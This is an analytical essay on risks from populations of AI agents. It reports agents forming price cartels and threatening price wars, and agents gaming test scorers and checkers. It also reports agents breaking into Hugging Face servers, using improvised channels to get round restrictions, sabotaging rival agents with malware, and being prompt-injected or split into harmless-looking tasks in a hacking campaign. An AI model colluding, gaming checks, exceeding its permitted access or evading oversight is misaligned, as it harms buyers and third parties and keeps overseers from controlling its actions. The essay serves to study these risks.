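To sustain the high price, two sellers need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, and ten sellers need at least 0.9. With ten charger shops, for instance, each earns $100 a day at the high price. Earning that forever is worth at least as much as the $1,000 from a price cut only if δ is 0.9 or more.

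We can use the condition to work out when a high price can last, but not whether sellers will reach one. Selling at cost is stable too, because a seller that raises its price when the others don't loses all its customers.

Software makes the condition much easier to meet by letting sellers reprice more often. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers who change their prices once a year have a δ of about 0.91, so a high price could hold among at most 11 of them. If they reprice daily, δ is about 0.9997 and the limit rises above 3,800. Collusion among 3,800 sellers is still implausible, because they would all have to settle on the same price and respond to every cut. But with daily repricing, sellers' impatience does little to protect buyers, who have to rely on other obstacles to collusion, such as price cuts that rivals cannot see or a single order so large that winning it is worth a price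 war. A seller that expects to close next week also has a low δ, however often it reprices, because δ includes the chance that there will be a next period.

### Agents that learn to charge more

A pricing agent can behave like these shops without doing the calculation. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, yet they ended up charging more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned from experience that price cuts lead to poor profits.

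Programs can also arrive at high prices by learning badly. A program that tries a lower price a few times while its rival is also experimenting may get poor results by chance and give up on lower prices. No threat of retaliation keeps the price high, so a more capable competitor can undercut the program without being punished. High prices of this sort should become rarer as pricing agents improve, but those sustained by a credible threat to retaliate against price cuts may not.

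*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical barriers for the older programs: they often needed long training, and competitors might exploit them. A language model needs no such training, because its general training already covers ideas such as price wars and it can follow instructions in ordinary language. In 2024, Fish and colleagues published what they claimed was the first experimental study of collusion among language-model pricing agents. Their agents soon set prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

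### Later tests with language models

Experiments since then have found the same tendency, most clearly when the agents could message each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete only on price. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

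Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, because sellers with equal costs who competed fiercely would also end up at the same price, just above 10. The case for collusion depends on how far above 10 the matched price was, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs for this experiment.

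The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors.

The longest series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and tries to make as much money as it can. The agents can message and trade with one another, and customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, formed a price-fixing cartel there.

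A later Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, accepted one such deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. In one message it pointed out that it and another member had deeper reserves and that the offender would run out of money first. The price war is the same punishment as in the charger example, except that the agent announced it in advance.

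Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence that Fable 5 colludes more than Opus 4.8 is weaker than the evidence that both collude.

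Agents that form cartels easily may also break them easily. A TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026) describes a test in July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors were all buying drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. With three sellers, keeping to the deal would have earned Sol 65 cents a drink on a third of the sales. Undercutting earned 64 cents a drink on nearly all of them, or almost three times as much in total, until the others responded. Across the runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Customers benefit when these deals break, although the agents may then make a new one.

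### What changes when the training changes

According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed its models' conduct in the Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the lying, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds disappeared. Andon Labs no longer found deception or power-seeking, but it reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. Andon Labs has the better evidence on the cartels because it ran the tests and quotes the model's messages.

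The change also had a drawback, because Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. When Opus 4.7 negotiated with suppliers, it also got prices about half as high. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that a model without practice against hostile agents will be easier to scam. He suspects that this lack of practice also explains why Opus 4.8 resisted some prompt injections less well. If he is right, a developer can't simply remove the training that makes an agent collude, because some of that training also protects the agent's principal.

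The improvement also did not last. Andon Labs reported Fable 5's cartels less than two weeks after its report on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 5, released in July, the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. Yet Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices in the Arena. A model can evidently do well in a broad audit and still fix prices when it has competitors.

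### Would this happen in a real market?

Simulated markets leave out much of what makes collusion difficult. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real sellers differ from one another, newcomers can enter, and competition law forbids cartels. Each of these might lower prices, though some more reliably than others.

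Differences between sellers matter because each seller must meet the condition separately. A seller with a share *s* of the customers at the high price will hold that price only if its own δ is at least 1 − *s*. A seller with 5% of the customers therefore needs a δ of at least 0.95, even if its larger rivals need far less. By undercutting them, it can bring the price down for everyone if it has enough stock to serve the customers it attracts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies the sellers' patience by instructing its agents to maximise profit over different lengths of time.

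Daily repricing removes much of this protection. With a δ of 0.9997, even a seller with one customer in a thousand would rather hold the price than undercut it. The remaining protection comes from differences in how sellers behave. GPT-5.5, for example, turned down every invitation to collude. One such seller may be enough to keep a market's prices low, but buyers cannot count on having one if most sellers use the same few models.

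Entry works in a similar way. A ninth seller in a market of eight raises the required δ only from 0.875 to 0.889, so the high price will probably survive if the newcomer's agent follows it. The sellers then split the customers among more firms, and newcomers keep arriving until each firm sells too little to cover its fixed costs. In that case buyers still overpay, but the extra money goes on surplus shops and warehouses instead of making the sellers rich. Entry lowers the price only if some newcomer prefers to undercut. None of the experiments described above tested this.

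The law is a more serious obstacle to the cartels in the Arena, because their members made their agreements in writing. If a company's agent did that, its messages would give the authorities evidence, provided someone read them. But competition law in the United States and the European Union generally allows a seller to watch its rivals' prices and match them independently. A ban on private channels would therefore leave sellers with something like Anthropic's public board, where collusion is legal and leaves less of a record.

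Knowing the law does not reliably restrain the agents. Opus 4.8 once decided against colluding because it was "probably against the rules". Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, then moved towards similar coordination. The models often knew that they were in a simulation and that no real customer would pay more, and they sometimes used this as an excuse. They might behave better in a real shop, but nobody has shown whether they do.

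Some evidence comes from a real market, though for simpler software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that had probably adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. One would expect this if the algorithms weakened competition, but not if they only helped each station estimate demand.

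The Arena's cartel rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real shops will collude. Companies with lawyers, competitors and real customers have reasons to stop an agent from writing to its rivals about prices. Tacit collusion is a stronger reason for concern, because frequent repricing makes it easier and the law does little to prevent it. Nobody yet knows how much tacit collusion would raise prices when language models set them.

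### How buying agents choose

A price cut wins customers only if buyers notice it. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft Research built before its tests on a live network, customers' agents searched for businesses, received offers and paid. Although agents can compare many offers, all the models tested strongly favoured the first one they received. As a result, replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

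A seller facing such buyers gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its price, so prices can stay high without any collusion among sellers. Buying agents that waited for several offers and compared them would restore some of the pressure on sellers to lower prices, and this change would be far simpler than detecting a cartel.

Microsoft's researchers also had dishonest sellers try to manipulate the buying agents, using methods that ranged from invented credentials and claims of popularity to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks, while prompt injection led GPT-4o to send its payments to the dishonest sellers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may not have these weaknesses. But a household that uses an old or cheap model may remain vulnerable for years.

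### Losing a negotiation without noticing

The clearest measurement of what a weaker agent costs its principal comes from a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled for them in an office chat channel without further human involvement. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

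Anthropic also ran three further versions of the market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Many items sold in more than one version, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for an item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

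Most people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was even-handed, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so people with a weak agent could not make up for it with better instructions.

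The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, whereas companies that constantly negotiate with the public have more to gain from a better agent. Each deal may be small, but a household that loses a few dollars on every purchase and believes each deal was fair sees no reason to switch agents.

Some of this loss may not be a population risk. Haiku might have bargained just as badly against a person, which would make its weakness a fault in a single agent. Anthropic did not include people as negotiators, so *Project Deal* cannot distinguish a single-agent fault from a population risk.

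### Congestion among similar agents

Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions often make the same decision, whereas people who face the same choice usually decide differently because they have different habits, information and moods. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

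Shared preferences are harmless when agents choose names, but they can cause congestion when agents choose servers or delivery times. Suppose 1,000 agents each want one of ten equally good delivery slots, and each slot has room for 120 orders. If the agents choose at random, about 100 pick each slot and almost everyone gets a delivery. Now suppose that 600 pick the same slot, the proportion that agreed on a name in Anthropic's experiment. Then 480 of their orders fail, nearly half of the total, even though the other nine slots have 1,080 places and only 400 orders.

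This is easy to fix, as it was with the retailer that had enough consoles for everybody, because agents can pick a slot at random or check how full each one is. Congestion is harder to prevent when each agent gains by adding to it. Anthropic had agents manage queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

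A simple model shows why agents keep sending so many requests. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and the system picks a request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it makes 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places. Once all ten do the same, each is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. An agent that then returns to one request a second on its own gets only about 0.4% of the places. The operator can remove the advantage of sending more requests by counting each agent once, however often it asks, as long as agents can't easily register under several names.

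Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would. This similarity can also work against collusion. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all cheated at the same moment, which sharply lowered their rewards. If selling agents did this, they would start a price war.

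### Who pays, and how to measure it

Buyers bear most of the loss from high prices, including buyers without an agent, who pay the same inflated price. Suppose competing sellers would sell 1,000 bottles of a drink at $1.70 each, while a cartel would sell 800 at $2.15. The buyers of those 800 bottles overpay by $360. People who would have bought the other 200 lose about $45 in value, if demand falls evenly as the price rises. The total loss to buyers is $405. With a wholesale price of $1.50, the sellers' profit rises by $320, from $200 to $520. The remaining $85 of the buyers' loss goes to no one.

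In practice, the $1.70 is hard to find because nobody observes the price that competition would have produced. An investigator can estimate it from costs, from prices before the agents arrived, or from similar markets where people still set the prices. Any of these estimates can be wrong if costs or demand have changed. A more direct test, which Calvano and colleagues ran in their simulation, is to have one seller cut its price without warning and record how the others respond. If they all cut sharply and then return together to the old high price, that is good evidence of collusion, and the investigator can get it without seeing their messages or source code.

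Detecting bad bargains calls for the method used in *Project Deal*, which assigned strong and weak agents at random and compared what they got for the same item. A satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. To measure congestion, a service's operator can count the requests it receives for each job it completes, and the principals who went unserved even though there was capacity for them.

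Refunds could in principle undo most of these losses, but the losses are spread thinly over people who don't know they have lost anything. A customer who overpays by 45 cents has no reason to complain, so a regulator who waits for complaints may never open a case.

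## Groups of agents that attack, sabotage or coordinate without permission

Attacks by AI agents can be easier to detect than price increases by sellers' agents, which buyers may never notice. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, soon noticed a break-in. On 16 July 2026 it announced that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible, although it did not know which model powered them. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They were being tested at the time, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

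### How a test turned into an attack

Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public details from their report.

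The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all fetched software from one shared store. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the store asking for ideas. Others found it and replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had written over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

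On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them. The next morning, it found an opening in Hugging Face's systems. After another agent confirmed the discovery, hundreds dropped their other projects and joined in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

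### What the agents were after

These agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some evidence of their aims. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in how the test was scored, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. It judged that about 60 were motivated mainly by the scoring and about 30 by solutions or records.

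OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents cheated by looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives are hard to tell apart, and they did not check the classifications in detail. On either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

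The agents also misunderstood the test. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents believed it existed and broke into another company to look for a way around it.

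Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

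### How much depended on the test

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, and several conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and some agents could work for days. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could solve their tasks mostly had no reason to use the board.

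After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. If each agent decided independently, a 100-fold reduction would leave seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might never find one another and so never form a group, but a population 100 times as large would bring the number back to 700. The 100-fold figure is also preliminary, and OpenAI is reporting on its own products.

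Agents also face impossible tasks outside hacking tests. Those doing office work will often run into broken links and missing files, as office workers do. In May, OpenAI asked an agent in training to complete a spreadsheet with material from links that it could not open. The agent tried to break into the shared software store to reach the links. A few days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents began to leave notes too.

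Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet grasp that the agents' communication was significant.

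### What the group added

Some of this would have happened without a group. In May, a single agent had used a Hugging Face user's exposed login to search for a file, and others had broken the rules of their tasks before they had any contact with other agents. The test for population risks attributes to the group only the harm beyond what the same agents would have done separately.

That extra harm can be large when an attack takes several steps. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of making any given one before its time runs out. An agent working alone must make all three, so the chance that any of the 700 succeeds is about one in 11,000. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is then 97%, and the chance that the group makes all three is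 91%.

These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the difference if an agent that can make one discovery can usually make the others. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to an instance of its research model in one passage, but its chronology describes agents that reproduced one another's techniques and reused one another's stolen logins. Wijk and colleagues credit one agent with finding the logins and the opening, and another with being the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

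The group could also run experiments that would have been no use to an agent working alone, because an agent could only learn how the scorer worked by submitting its answer, which ended its run. Agents on the board that were nearly out of time left behind small programs that would report on the scorer after they had stopped. Others risked wrecking their own tasks to test an idea. When one agent hesitated, another wrote that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and the hesitant agent appears to have given in.

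Some agents organised the rest. One issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have. They add that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied, and that they can't tell how much of the coordination was a distraction.

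Much of this account depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for the investigators and was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and may have made them look better coordinated than they were. The message count is more reliable because it comes from the message board's archive. Measuring the group's contribution directly would require running the same test with the board blocked.

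### Other groups that formed unasked

Researchers later discovered an earlier case that did not involve hacking tests. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, apparently in mid-June. They were supposed to look things up on the web without writing on any pages. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, which became public in September.

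The wiki is some evidence that such groups also form outside hacking tests. It doesn't show how common they are among customers' agents, because these agents, like the earlier ones, were OpenAI's own and had a task with answers to find. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggests that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication channels. The two boards are consistent with that, but they came from one developer within a few weeks. OpenAI found that some of its models had learned to improvise channels during training and had received rewards for tasks in which they did so. Other developers' models may not have learned to do this.

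A Google DeepMind experiment that Clark describes comes closer to isolating what agents do when their peers cheat. One hundred agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they had a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted solutions. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get answers to the remaining 34 accepted.

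Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine did so readily, and five hesitated before giving in to competitive pressure. Another 24 refused and protested, some by filing bug reports or calling for the cheaters to lose credit. The other 62 never learned of the trick because the problems ran out so fast.

Of the 38 agents that knew, 37% cheated, whereas more than 90% of the established members of OpenAI's board joined the attack. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and instructions all differed. Agents also tended to reach OpenAI's board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, whereas DeepMind put all of its agents in the same library. The protesters failed because nobody was reading their reports while the experiment ran, and they could not remove a false proof themselves.

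### Unsanctioned actions in the UK tests

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the tests ran from 25 to 28 July on two simulated corporate networks.

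AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent pressured a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept malicious code. The volunteer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but one of the seven models accounts for nearly all the actions, so the average doesn't describe any particular model. It is also unclear how much other agents contributed. Anderson notes that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. But an agent can write to a volunteer without such help, so only some unknown share of the 19 acts of misconduct was a population risk.

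### A campaign that people directed

People can also deliberately assemble a group of agents for an attack, though nobody asked for the one on Hugging Face. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. The hackers chose the aim. Anderson reports that one part of their system divided the work into small tasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

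All these agents worked for the same hackers and did what the hackers wanted. The danger came from dividing the work, because each task could look harmless to the agent that received it. An agent that saw the whole plan would have had more reason to refuse. The remedies also differ from those for the Hugging Face case. Training the agents to have better goals would not have changed the hackers' goals, but a provider that can connect the tasks has a chance to recognise the campaign, and there are people to prosecute.

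### Agents that sabotage one another

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents fought each other when they should have stopped to ask, unlike the agents on OpenAI's board, which cooperated when they should have worked alone. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the server software of one application, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours at a time and repeated the experiment with various Claude models. The idea came from behaviour it had seen in real use.

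When the agents noticed that something was undoing their work, they often tried to stop it. They tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to sabotage, using what Anthropic (quoted by Anderson) calls "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". None of the instructions called for hostility, which required only that each agent treat its rivals' work as an obstacle to its own.

Other episodes ended in a truce, which was better for the server but not necessarily for the users, as the title of *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) suggests. One application cannot be written entirely in three languages, so if the agents agree on one, two users don't get what they asked for, and if the agents agree to stop, no user does. The users could have quickly settled the conflict by choosing a language, but a truce among agents takes that choice away from them,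 possibly without their knowledge.

This is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, because a better outcome was available to everyone. If an agent would have treated a human colleague's edits with more respect, nearly all the damage counts as a population risk. Replacing two of the agents with a person would test whether it would have. The three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether models from different developers would fight more or less.

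### Do coordinated agents find more weaknesses?

Anthropic also had agents search software for security vulnerabilities, some as a coordinated group and others independently. The coordinated group found 266 and the independent agents found 21, but coordination may not account for all of the difference, because the group's search was larger. The group used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which are a rough measure of how much work it does. It also searched more of the code, because each independent agent had only its assigned section.

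An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose the independent agents used 6 million tokens to search a fifth of the code, while the group used 60 million to search all of it. If the group's effort and finds were spread evenly, it used 12 million tokens on that fifth, twice as many as the independent agents, and found about 53 of its 266 vulnerabilities there. With only as many tokens as the independent agents, the group would have found about 27 there, compared with their 21. The gain from coordination would fall from more than twelve times to about 1.3 times.

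Halving the number of vulnerabilities found when halving the tokens is a crude adjustment, because agents find the easy vulnerabilities first. Anthropic avoided this adjustment by plotting vulnerabilities against tokens, with a separate line for those the group found in the independent agents' sections. Anderson interprets the result as showing that groups and single agents find a similar number of vulnerabilities with the same number of tokens.

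He doubts that the same holds for real attacks. Agents that work in parallel can do more before the defenders react, and one that finds an unusual weakness can tell the others to look for the same kind elsewhere. The agents in Anthropic's count may have gained little by sharing because each vulnerability was valuable by itself. Sharing could help more in a break-in that needs three discoveries in a row, since the first two achieve nothing without the third.

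### Lessons from the incidents

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from the Hugging Face, AISI and GTG-1002 cases. The best supported is that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. Each of GTG-1002's tasks could look acceptable even though the campaign as a whole was not, and OpenAI's agents gained abilities from one another's discoveries. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone. He argues that developers still mostly test and monitor agents one at a time.

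The agents on the message board misbehaved because of a situation they shared, and many did so at once because they ran on the same models. They did not need a hidden goal that they pursued everywhere, like the one an AI system has in many accounts of catastrophic risk. Anderson expects agents to go wrong together both through contact with each other and through shared surroundings, such as a codebase that all of a developer's agents read. He recommends that any model that monitors agents should differ from them, and ideally come from another family of models.

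The DeepMind experiment is a partial counterexample, because some agents cheated and others protested even though they all ran on the same model. But the damage didn't require every agent to cheat, since 14 were enough to use up all the problems.

Anderson also draws the practical lesson that training against one kind of failure can encourage another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to other agents. If developers instead reward each agent for its share of the result, agents may exaggerate their contributions or hide their work from rivals that could copy it. Competitive training may produce agents that bully others, as some did in Vending-Bench Arena.

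The agents on OpenAI's message board cooperated against the rules, but they also overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Some free-riding would have slowed the attack, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents did not seem to free-ride.

### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson's boldest lesson is that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to seek out others. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread best because the agents that hold them try hardest to gain influence. And groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the most persistent. He calls the Hugging Face evidence mixed.

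The agents did seek help because they were stuck, which fits the argument. But they were stuck on impossible tasks, and a task can be impossible without being ambitious. The argument depends on which agents still get stuck as models improve. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 agents have very ambitious goals and 90% of those get stuck, while only 5% of the others do. Then 900 ambitious agents and 4,950 ordinary ones seek help, so the ambitious are 15% of the total. If better models cut the ordinary rate to 0.5%, the ambitious become 65%. But even a much more capable agent can't open a link to a deleted file. If such faults keep the ordinary rate at 2%, the ambitious remain a minority, at 31%.

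After the group formed, its methods became far more ambitious, going from requests for hints to breaking into a company within three days. Wijk and colleagues classified 100 agents' reasons for joining and found that 66 of those agents also showed a broader interest in gaining access to infrastructure or logins, which might be useful for many purposes. This broader interest is the best evidence of growing ambition in this case.

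The agents' goal stayed narrow. They searched Hugging Face's systems for information about the scorer. The coordinator that had issued so many assignments also sent agents to check whether those systems were connected to the programs they had to attack in the test. When they found no connection, it appeared to lose interest. Agents seeking power for its own sake would have had reason to keep what they had gained. The decline in activity is weaker evidence of a narrow goal, because so many agents stopped running at about the same time. The methods may matter more than the goal in estimating severity, since Hugging Face's losses would have been the same if the agents had had a more ambitious goal.

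The board's return after OpenAI erased it gives little support to the argument about survival, because no group survived and new agents built the new board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while earlier agents were using such boards, so a learned habit explains the return at least as well as competition among groups does.

The evidence about the agents' motives also covers a short period, because Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems, partly by using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store. The transcripts from the six days in between would be the best place to look for a change in the agents' goals.

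## Failures that spread through markets and infrastructure

Suppose the pharmacies in a city use AI agents to order their stock. A manufacturer changes its label format, and every agent that runs on a certain model reads empty shelves as full. Another week, one agent sees a medicine running short and orders double. When the other agents see the wholesaler's stock drop, they order double too. Later, all the agents work correctly, but the one payment service they all use is down, so no deliveries leave the warehouse.

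In these cases, a small fault becomes a large one without anyone launching an attack or breaking a rule. This happens because the agents fail together, react to one another's reactions, or depend on the same service.

### Agents that fail together

Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *q* of failing on any given day. The average share that fails is *q*, whether or not the failures are related. How much the share differs from that average from day to day depends on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two agents. ρ is 0 if any two agents fail independently, and 1 if they always fail on the same days.

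Each agent contributes a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), and each pair contributes a covariance of ρ*q*(1 − *q*). Adding up the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *N*², gives the variance of the share that fails:

*q*(1 − *q*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

With *q* at 1% and 10,000 agents, an average of 100 fail each day. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.1 percentage points, or ten agents, so 200 failures in one day would almost never happen. If ρ is 0.1, the average is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 3.1 percentage points, or more than 300 agents.

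A larger population makes the share more predictable only if the failures are nearly independent. The part of the variance that comes from ρ does not shrink as *N* grows, as these standard deviations show (in percentage points, with *q* at 1%):

| ρ | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The formula still leaves out how bad the worst day is. A correlation of about 0.1 could mean all 10,000 agents fail together one day in 1,000 and about 90 fail on every other day, or it could mean about 1,090 fail one day in eleven and none fail on the other days. The average and standard deviation are nearly the same in both cases. But a city that could cope with 2,000 failures a day would be overwhelmed about once every three years in the first case and never in the second.

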